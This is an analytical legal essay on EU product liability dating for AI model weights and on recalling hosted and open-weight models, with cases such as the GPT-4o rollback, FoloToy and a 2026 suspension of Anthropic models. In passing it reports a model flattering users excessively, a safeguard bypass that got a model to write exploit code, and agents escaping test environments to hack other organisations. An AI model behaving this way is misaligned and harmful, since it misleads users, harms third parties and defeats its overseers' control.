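People can copy model weights without limit, so the date of placing on the market could be either the day of first release or the day each person receives a copy.

The Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) treats every unit separately, so a new kettle gets its own date even if the maker has sold the same kind for years. According to ICAEW (2022), a professional body for accountants, the guide is not binding but is key to interpreting EU product rules. An individual kettle is easy to identify, but software developers have disagreed about what counts as an individual product in software. In *Placing software on the market*, a post on a mailing list about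 software regulation, Dw (2025) quotes another member's summary of the two options: either the software is the product, or each download is.

The Commission set a single date for placing all online copies of a software version on the market in its draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026). It reasoned that a manufacturer offering finished software online has in effect made a "virtually infinite" number of copies and supplied them all at once. In its example, a company first offers version 1.0.0 of a program on 1 January 2028, and a copy that a customer buys on 15 January still counts as placed on the market on 1 January. Version 1.0.1 keeps the same date unless the update is a substantial modification. The Commission treats a copy on a USB stick differently because the stick is a physical product.

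Orrick reports that the final guidance of 27 July 2026 keeps this approach but treats variants with different components, configurations or functions as separate products. By that logic, the small, large, base and chat versions of a model would each have their own date.

The draft states that it doesn't apply to other EU laws, but there are good reasons to follow it under the 2024 Directive. The two laws define "placing on the market" in nearly the same words, and both draw on the EU's common framework for product rules. In *O'Byrne v Sanofi Pasteur* (2006), a vaccine case under the old directive, the Court of Justice held that a manufacturer puts a product into circulation when the product leaves the production process and enters a marketing process in the form offered to the public. A weights file arguably does both on the day the developer publishes it.

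Rules written for AI are of limited help in dating each copy of a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's first upload to a public repository as placing it on the market, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes. That suggests a single date, but the duties in question apply to the model as a whole, so the Commission did not need to date each copy.

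Recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus on AI offers some support for the opposite view. Under that recital, the first unit's date of placement determines whether a type of high-risk system qualifies for the exemption for systems already on the market. Later units "may continue to be placed on the market", which implies that each unit normally has its own date of placement.

Downloaded weights seem more likely to have a single date than a separate one for each download, but no authority settles the point under the 2024 Directive. Suppose a developer publishes weights on 20 November 2026, and a woman downloads them in April 2027 and is hurt in May. If there is a single date, the 1985 Directive governs her claim. She may have to argue that software is a product, and she can't rely on the new rules on disclosure, presumptions and missing updates. Someone who downloads the same file in 2030 would be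 in the same position. If each download has its own date, the 2024 Directive protects her but not someone who downloaded the same file in November 2026.

Even with a single date, old weights can end up under the new law. A company that builds them into an app first sold in 2027 is liable under the new law for the whole app. Under recital 40, a provider that substantially modifies a hosted model counts as supplying the modified product when it makes the change. A chatbot launched in November 2026 could therefore move to the new law if its provider substantially modifies the model in 2027, while the published file stays under the old law.

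### The ten-year limit

The ten-year limit in Article 17 doesn't affect someone who sues before it expires. The limit is 25 years for injuries that appear too slowly for the victim to sue within ten, such as a cancer caused by a chemical wrongly described as safe in a model's output. Victims must also sue within three years of the date they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable.

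If a developer publishes weights on 1 March 2027 and all copies share that date, claims expire on 1 March 2037. Someone who downloads the file in 2038 would never have a claim under the Directive, even if the developer was still offering it. If each download had its own date, that person would have until 2048, and the developer's liability could continue for as long as it left the file online. Under Recital 57, liability should not be unlimited. But a company that makes the same kettle for decades is in a similar position, because each kettle has its own ten-year period.

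Under recital 58, an update doesn't restart the ten-year period unless it is a substantial modification, which depends more on the update's effects than on its size. In Star's example, based on the Cyber Resilience Act guidance, a small "remember me" feature is a substantial modification because it creates new ways to steal a user's login. A large security patch usually isn't one. Letting a chatbot make payments could restart the period, while extensive retraining that only made its medical answers safer probably wouldn't.

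A hosted model that changes slightly every week might never have a substantial update, yet be very different after three years. The Directive has no express rule on adding up small changes. But its fallback definition of a substantial modification refers to the product's "original performance, purpose or type" and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment, so it would make sense to compare each new version with the original rather than with the previous week's. Otherwise, a provider could change its model completely in small steps, and claims against it would still expire ten years after the first launch.

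## Recalls of software and hosted models

Recalls are meant to remove a dangerous product before it hurts someone else, since compensation comes only after an injury. Switching off a hosted model stops new sales and withdraws it from existing users at the same time, whereas a kettle maker has to stop sales and recall the units already sold in separate steps.

### Recall and withdrawal

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation defines a recall as any measure aimed at getting back a product that consumers already have, and a withdrawal as any measure aimed at preventing a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. For example, a company withdraws a kettle by removing it from shops and warehouses, and recalls it by getting it back from consumers.

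The AI Act defines withdrawal in almost the same way but has a wider definition of recall. Under Article 3(16), a recall can aim to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. This suits software better, because users don't physically return a chatbot. But the definition covers only systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Read literally, it would not cover switching off a companion app that only private individuals use, though lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended that.

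American law uses "recall" and "withdrawal" differently. In the FDA's rules, a recall includes correcting a product where it is, and a "market withdrawal" involves only a minor violation or none. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a company to stop distribution, warn the public, and offer a repair, replacement or refund, and people tend to call the combination a recall. The owner of a recalled car usually gets it back after the repair.

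For hosted models, recall and withdrawal are hard to tell apart. The AI Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use, and a hosting provider supplies its model again every time someone uses it. If the provider stops, neither existing nor new users have access. The distinction still matters for weights that people have already downloaded.

### How a kettle recall works

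Suppose several owners complain that their kettle's thermostat sticks. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a recall would go roughly as follows:

1. **Report.** The maker has to investigate the complaints and record them. Once it has reason to believe that the kettle is dangerous, it must immediately inform the authorities through an EU website, the Safety Business Gateway. It must also report any accident in which the kettle killed or seriously injured someone.
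2. **Risk finding.** The maker and the authorities consider how likely the kettle is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. A risk that calls for rapid intervention is a "serious risk".
3. **Stop-sale.** The maker tells importers, shops and online marketplaces, which stop selling the kettle.
4. **Notice.** The maker contacts every owner it can identify and publicises the recall to reach the rest. The notice must tell owners to stop using the kettle at once, and it must not play down the danger with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary".
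5. **Remedy.** The maker normally offers a free choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund.
6. **Tracking.** Authorities can ask for regular progress reports and decide when the maker has done enough.

The American procedure is similar but starts faster, because a company generally has 24 hours to report a possible substantial hazard to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Recalls of household goods tend to fail at the fourth and fifth steps. The Commission's staff estimated in 2017 that only about 6% of recalled products already in consumers' hands were corrected. Many consumers never hear about the recall, and others don't think a cheap product is worth the trouble.

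Software can make those two steps much easier. The regulation lets consumers carry out a repair themselves if it is easy and safe, and it mentions free software updates as one way a company can help.

### Vehicles repaired by software

In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after finding 11 crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance had hit vehicles or people at emergency scenes. Autopilot includes Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. NHTSA concluded that the car's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing Autosteer.

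Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed in December 2023 to recall just over two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It sent the cars a software update, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver turned Autosteer on, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

Although the update reached the cars quickly, it may not have solved the problem. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the remedy worked, and soon cited 20 crashes involving updated cars. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. A remote recall therefore needs the last step as much as a kettle recall does, but the authority has to check whether the product has become safer rather than count the updated units.

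Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. The month before, a car with a human driver had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise updated the software to keep its vehicles stopped after such a crash. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

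Cruise operated the fleet itself, so it had no owners to trace or persuade. It had already taken its driverless taxis off the road after California suspended its permits, and it promised to install the update before they returned. A hosted model is more like this fleet than like two million privately owned Teslas. But Cruise could describe the fault precisely and check whether the new software would have kept the taxi still in the same situation. A general-purpose model rarely fails in only one situation, so its provider can't test a correction as thoroughly.

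### OpenAI's rollback and a talking bear

*What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI incidents, found that AI companies led 97 of the content removals and product recalls it examined, regulators led 20, and end users led 16. OpenAI's reversal of a change to ChatGPT in April 2025 is probably the best-known example involving a general-purpose model.

On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people excessively. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's test results had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version,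 which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI reversed the update within a few days and users had to do nothing, whereas a kettle maker might not complete a recall in a year. But no authority assessed the risk, approved the remedy or decided when it was complete. Restoring an earlier version also helps only if that version was safe. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so his parents' lawsuit concerns earlier versions of ChatGPT.

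The second case involved Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the company FoloToy that used GPT-4o. In November 2025, the PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests in which the bear told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and discussed sexual topics in detail. FoloToy suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off the company's access for breaking its policies. FoloToy resumed sales later that month, saying it had strengthened the safeguards.

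FoloToy's suspension of sales was a withdrawal, because it did nothing about the bears already sold. OpenAI's decision was closer to a recall in the AI Act's sense, since any bear that relied on its model would have lost access to it. Everyone else could still use GPT-4o. That seems the right result, because much of the danger came from giving small children information that is safe to give adults, such as where people usually keep matches.

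### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

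Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for access by any foreign national anywhere in the world and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreigners living there, including some of Anthropic's staff.

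The order applied immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

In his letter, Lutnick cited laws on exports of civilian technology with intelligence uses but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The government seems to have been concerned about a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model had identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

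Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, objected that a narrow potential bypass should not be a reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It added that no company could yet make a model immune to bypasses, so the same standard would stop almost every new release. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

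The lack of reported harm doesn't help Anthropic's case much, because authorities recall products such as kettles before anyone is injured. Even a minor bypass might be a sign that worse ones exist. Anthropic's comparison with other models is more persuasive, because removing Fable 5 would have protected very few people if an attacker could get the same help from models still on sale. However, the evidence that other models offered the same help comes mostly from Anthropic's own tests, and the government has not published its reasoning.

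*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some outside observers saw the order as further punishment after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Others thought the company had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers complained that the ban was hampering defensive work, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

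Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks" the models now presented, and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence.

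According to Cyber Security News, the letter lifting the controls relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on releasing current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained about blocked questions on basic biology.

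The suspension was in effect a recall, but product safety law played no part in it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that Congress has created no federal regime for stopping AI systems, and that the executive order on AI signed shortly before the suspension doesn't say who may halt one. An anonymous commentary, VERIK's *The Recall That Was Issued* (2026), argues that the government used an all-or-nothing tool because it had no other. Export controls are designed to keep goods from crossing a border, and they can't easily separate a dangerous use of a model from a harmless one.

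### One dangerous use and a million harmless ones

When a provider shuts down a general-purpose model because it helps hackers, it also takes the model away from translators, students and accountants. Apps that other companies have built on the model may stop working too. Greenberg Traurig warned such companies that switching to another model could require new validation and checks on how it handles their data. A kettle recall also removes harmless uses, since most of the recalled kettles would have boiled water safely for years, but each owner loses only one function and can easily buy another kettle.

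An example with invented figures shows how much the alternatives to a recall matter. A hosted model handles 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The provider can add a filter that blocks 99% of the dangerous requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests lost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 990 | About 50,000 |
| Shutdown | 1,000 | About 10 million |

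The filter blocks about 50 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Shutting the model down as well would stop the last 10 dangerous requests, but it would also block nearly a million harmless requests for each of them. That might be justified if one of those 10 people could use the answer to start an epidemic, but it would be absurd if they all wanted help finding a minor software bug.

If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A hosting provider can watch for repeated attempts and suspend the account, so the filter works better alongside other precautions.

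Providers have already used a range of remedies:

| Remedy | Example | What remains available |
|---|---|---|
| Change the standing instructions | OpenAI's first response to the GPT-4o problem | Everything, but the model may not follow the instructions |
| Block one kind of request | Fable 5's new classifier | Everything except the blocked requests and some that resemble them |
| Disable one function | Google's pause on Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024 | All other functions |
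| Cut off one customer | OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy | The whole model, for everyone else |
| Restore an earlier version | OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o | Whatever the earlier version could do |
| Shut the model down | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Only the provider's other models |

*Beyond Training* (2026) recommends that platforms write down in advance how they will limit the rate of use, suspend a customer, retire a version or, in a catastrophe, close the platform. It describes these measures as ready to use against ordinary misuse but less effective against people who fine-tune the model.

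Disabling one function works best when it can be cleanly separated from the rest. Google could pause Gemini's generation of pictures of people and leave its other functions running. Hacking can't be separated this way in a language model, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same ability whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. The Amazon researchers' technique, as Anthropic understood it, was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws, which programmers do every day. A provider can block requests that look suspicious, but it can't be sure that removing the dangerous ability from the weights would leave the useful one intact.

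An authority should generally choose the narrowest remedy that makes the risk acceptable. If the danger is severe and no narrow remedy exists yet, it makes sense to shut the model down while the provider builds one. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and Anthropic used that time to train the classifier. The trouble is that nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass had to be. Anthropic has since proposed scoring bypasses on four criteria:

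- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first. Other companies have also left the threshold vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to remove a model from the market "as a last resort", and criticises the plan for lacking a stated trigger.

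If the General Product Safety Regulation applied to a recalled chatbot, a provider that shut it down would also have to offer its customers a remedy. A refund would be worth nothing to someone who used the chatbot for free. A replacement has to be of the same type and at least the same quality, so moving users to a weaker model might not qualify.

### The Commission's power under Article 93

Unlike the United States, the EU has a law that expressly provides for recalling a general-purpose model. Article 93 of the AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*, allows the Commission to ask a provider to do three things "where necessary and appropriate":

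- comply with the Act's duties on matters such as documentation, copyright and appointing a representative
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

This power took effect on 2 August 2026, along with the power to fine developers. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

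The Article uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. The procedure therefore allows for a narrow remedy, such as Fable 5's classifier, before anyone has to shut a model down.

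The third item sets out no specific grounds for a recall. The Commission could argue that it need only show that a recall is necessary and appropriate. A provider would reply that such a drastic measure must relate to a breach of the Act or to a systemic risk. The provider's reading seems better, especially for smaller models, whose providers have mostly paperwork duties. If such a model gave dangerous medical advice, authorities would probably do better to act against the app that offered the advice.

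Providers also get more protection than Anthropic had in June. Recital 164, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces, gives them the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance. Under that law, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a response, though it can act first in an emergency.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds a faster route, in force since 10 August. If the European Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. A bypass would therefore not be enough unless it pointed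 to a breach, such as a failure to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Whether "recall" covers models

Article 93 refers to recalling "the model", but Article 3(16) defines only the "recall of an AI system", and Article 3(17) likewise defines withdrawal only for AI systems. The drafters could have included models, as they did in the definitions of placing and making available on the market. The 2026 amendments to the Act did not close this gap.

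A court would probably reject a provider's argument that recalling a model has no legal meaning, since that reading would make part of Article 93 useless, and recital 164 also refers to recalling a model. The court would more likely give "recall" its ordinary meaning or borrow the definition for systems. For a hosted model, the result is the same either way, because the provider can only take the model out of service.

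The gap matters more for the limits of a recall, because the Act doesn't say whether recalling a model also obliges other companies to disable apps that contain it. Article 20, as quoted in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025), will require the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". Article 93 has no matching list for models and is addressed only to their providers. If a hosted model were recalled, an app built on it would stop working or switch to another model, whether or not the Act required this. A company that ran its own copy of the model could keep its app running unless an authority took separate action against the company.

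The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 yet. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the agents that had broken out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January, but a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. These would be awkward first cases for a recall because the incidents happened during internal tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act's research exemption covers them. Even if the exemption doesn't apply, taking a model away from the public would do little to stop its developer from running another unsafe test.

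## Published weights that cannot be taken back

Anthropic could obey the US government's order at once because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on servers it controlled. If it had published the weights, it could have deleted only its own copies. To stop the use of other copies, someone would have had to find them and persuade or force their holders to delete them.

### What a recall could reach

A developer can remove its own download page in minutes, and the Commission could request this under Article 93 of the AI Act. In EU terms, removing the page is only a withdrawal, since existing copies remain.

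Model and code repositories such as Hugging Face and GitHub also hold copies and altered versions that other users have uploaded. A repository can find exact copies with a checksum, but it would have to look for fine-tuned or compressed versions by name and description, which uploaders can change.

It isn't clear that EU product law could force a repository to do this. Article 93 applies only to the model's provider. The General Product Safety Regulation lets authorities order online marketplaces to take down dangerous products, but it defines a marketplace as a place where traders sell to consumers, and most published weights are free.

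Cloud companies matter most for large models. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that running even a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips. Those chips cost about $200,000, so most people would rent them. For this reason, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considers a model's size and use important in judging whether takedown requests would work. But small models can run without a cloud company. Solaiman and colleagues mention a smaller version of a DeepSeek model that runs on a personal computer. A cloud company would also find it much easier to remove a model from its own catalogue than to detect one that a customer has loaded onto rented chips.

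Companies that sell apps built on the model are easier to find, because they have names, addresses and customers. An authority could act against each one, but there may be hundreds, and each would need time to switch to another model.

A developer could also try to use its licence to make users update or stop. Some common open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, grant permission irrevocably, so the developer can't withdraw it just because it has changed its mind. It could write its own licence and reserve the right to require these things. That would influence companies that worry about being sued, but probably not many others. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

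Some developers make people register before downloading the weights, so that they can email those users about a danger and a corrected version. This is the closest equivalent to a manufacturer's recall notice, but it doesn't reach anyone who got the file from somebody else.

A recall could not reliably reach copies on private computers, on servers in countries that don't cooperate, or on BitTorrent, a system that passes files directly between users' computers. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent in December 2023, so that release never depended on one website. People can run private copies without connecting to the developer, and an authority would have no way to tell how many people were still using the model.

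### LLaMA, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Gemma

No authority appears to have ordered a recall of published weights yet. The nearest precedents are removals by companies, for reasons ranging from copyright to a senator's complaint.

Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, under a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the model's files on the message board 4chan, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta didn't deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

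In a copyright notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) responded by asking GitHub to remove a repository for downloading the model. Meta stated that most of the forks (other users' copies of the repository) also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

One letter removed 403 pages from GitHub, but the BitTorrent link didn't depend on GitHub. In June, two US senators complained to Meta that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a statement from Senator Josh Hawley's office. The next month Meta published a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so it then had little reason to try to remove the old files.

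Copyright would be a poor basis for safety recalls. It helped Meta because Meta owned the files and wanted them removed, but an authority couldn't use it against a developer that had published a model on purpose. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training program, not a person, produces the numbers.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the New York company Runway published in 2022, is closer to a product safety case. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train the model. David Thiel, who wrote the report, told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering versions of the model for download.

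The organisation behind the dataset took it offline immediately. The model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, a few days after a researcher asked the company why it was still available. Runway described the removal as the planned retirement of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

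By then people had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), though repeat and automated downloads probably make up much of that figure. The model was still on another platform, Civitai, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Users have since put copies back on Hugging Face. One page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, is labeled an archival re-upload, and another, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, is labeled a mirror of the page that Runway took down.

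A binding order would have been more effective because it could have covered Civitai and the re-uploads, and could have been issued without waiting eight months for a company to lose interest in its model. But it would have done little about the millions of earlier downloads.

The third case concerns Gemma, a family of small open-weight models from Google. Senator Marsha Blackburn said Gemma had invented a criminal allegation against her. According to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, by 3 November 2025, but developers could still reach Gemma through a programming interface. Google said it had never meant consumers to use Gemma or rely on it for facts, but VentureBeat points out that AI Studio was simple enough for non-developers to use.

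In a letter to Google on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) objected that the removal hadn't contained the model, because developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, and told Google to shut its models down until it could control them. Google could shut down the models it hosted, but not the copies of Gemma that people had already downloaded.

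Blackburn was right that the weights were still in use, but removing the model from AI Studio was a sensible response to the danger. An invented accusation does the most harm when an ordinary person asks a question and believes the answer, which could easily happen in AI Studio. A programmer who downloads a small model is more likely to know that it makes things up.

### How many recalled goods come back

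It is easy to exaggerate the difference between weights and physical goods, because physical recalls also leave many dangerous products in use. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, calculates a completion rate for each vehicle recall:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach)

Major makers of cars and light trucks repaired an average of 62.1% of the vehicles they recalled from 2018 to 2022, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). The average gives large recalls more weight, and the agency normally counts repairs after five quarters. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives a similar figure for a longer period and finds that a vehicle's age affects the repair rate most, because owners of new cars still visit the dealer, while older cars have often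 changed hands. In the recall of Takata's airbags, the largest in US history, up to 30% of the vehicles were unreachable.

Recalls of household goods work less well once the goods have been sold. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) found an overall correction rate of 65% in 865 closed cases. The rate for products already with consumers was only about 6%. The overall rate is much higher because it includes stock still held by manufacturers, distributors and shops, which is much easier to retrieve. WHIO-TV reports that the non-profit Kids in Danger found a rate of 22% for children's products recalled in 2022.

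| Recalled goods (United States) | Share corrected |
|---|---|
| Vehicles up to three years old | About 87% |
| All vehicles, recalls begun 2012–2022 | 65.8% |
| Consumer products, including unsold stock | 65% |
| Children's products recalled in 2022 | 22% |
| Consumer products already with consumers | About 6% |

The low figures may understate how many products are out of use. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that people may throw away a cheap product without claiming a refund. The company can't count a discarded product as corrected.

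Nobody could calculate a recall completion rate for model weights, because nobody knows how many copies exist, and the number can grow during the recall. Once a company has recovered 65,000 of 100,000 faulty kettles, at most 35,000 of them can still burn someone. But if 65% of the people holding a model delete it, any one of the others can make enough new copies in an afternoon to replace those deleted.

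A recall of published weights could work tolerably well against accidents but do very little about deliberate misuse. Suppose a published model gives dangerous advice about medicines. Most people who follow the advice get it through an app or a popular website, and they have no wish to keep using a faulty model. If apps and websites responsible for 65% of that use switch to another model, accidental injuries should fall by roughly 65%, about the same as in a vehicle recall. But a criminal who wants the model because it is dangerous needs to find only one remaining copy.

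### The argument for proof before release

Because recalls are so weak against misuse, some people want developers to show that a model is safe before they publish it. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can reverse the publication of weights.
2. Evidence that a model is seriously dangerous may appear only after people have used it for a while.
3. An authority that waits for such evidence may therefore learn of the danger when it can no longer do much about it.
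4. So the developer should have to produce evidence of safety first.

The first two steps have good support. NTIA accepts that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arise only after the models concerned are public. However, hosted models can provide some warning, because open-weight models tend to follow the best hosted ones by a few months. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, cite an October 2025 estimate of about three months. An authority can watch what people do with hosted models to get some idea of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. That may leave enough time to design a test, though not much time to pass a law.

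An example with invented figures shows what irreversibility adds. A new model has a 1% chance of being seriously dangerous, in which case it causes €1 billion of damage a year. If the provider hosts the model, it notices the danger and shuts the model down after three months. If the provider publishes the weights, people misuse them for five years, until better defences make the model harmless. A test that costs €5 million would catch half of all dangerous models before release.

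| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if the model is dangerous | €250 million | €5 billion |
| Expected damage, at a 1% chance | €2.5 million | €50 million |
| Expected saving from the test | €1.25 million | €25 million |

The test is well worth its cost for the published weights but not for the hosted model. Irreversibility can therefore justify stricter checks on open-weight releases even if the two models are identical.

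This supports requiring developers to test their models, but not to prove them safe. No developer can show that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so a strict burden of proof would effectively ban such models. Nobel and colleagues make this objection to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They argue that developers of the most advanced open-weight models could not have met the bill's safety certification requirements, because they can't update other people's copies, enforce safeguards on them or prevent harmful uses.

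OpenAI has tried a more achievable standard. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that a capable attacker might do with it. According to the company's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the altered model still performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its high-risk threshold in both fields. The altered model may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would not substantially advance what open-weight models could do.

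People who have the weights can remove the safeguards, so testing an altered model is a much better guide to the risk than testing how often the original model refuses a request. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it examined only two kinds of danger. The result also depended on what attackers could do in 2025. If someone later finds a better way to draw abilities out of the same weights, OpenAI can't undo the release, even if it repeats the test.

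### Added risk, outside repair and leaks

Many critics of early restrictions say that only added risk should count. NTIA calls this marginal risk, and it must be greater than the risk from each of these: similar models whose weights are not public, other technology such as search engines, and weights already released.

This serious objection can change the result of the example above. If criminals could do 90% of the damage with tools they already have, the test would prevent only €2.5 million of new damage, less than its €5 million cost. The test covers its cost only if at least a fifth of the damage is new.

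But the comparison has to be with tools that will remain available. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, which it could retire or restrict at any time. A published model that only matches a hosted one still adds risk, because it will still be available after the hosted one is gone. Small increases in risk can also add up, because each published model raises the baseline for the next. NTIA itself warns that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

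Supporters of openness also argue that outsiders can study and repair published models. The Stable Diffusion case partly supports this argument. Researchers found the abuse images because the training dataset was public, and the dataset's owners worked with them and with child protection groups to remove more than 2,000 links. Many open-weight developers publish no training data, so outsiders couldn't do the same for their models.

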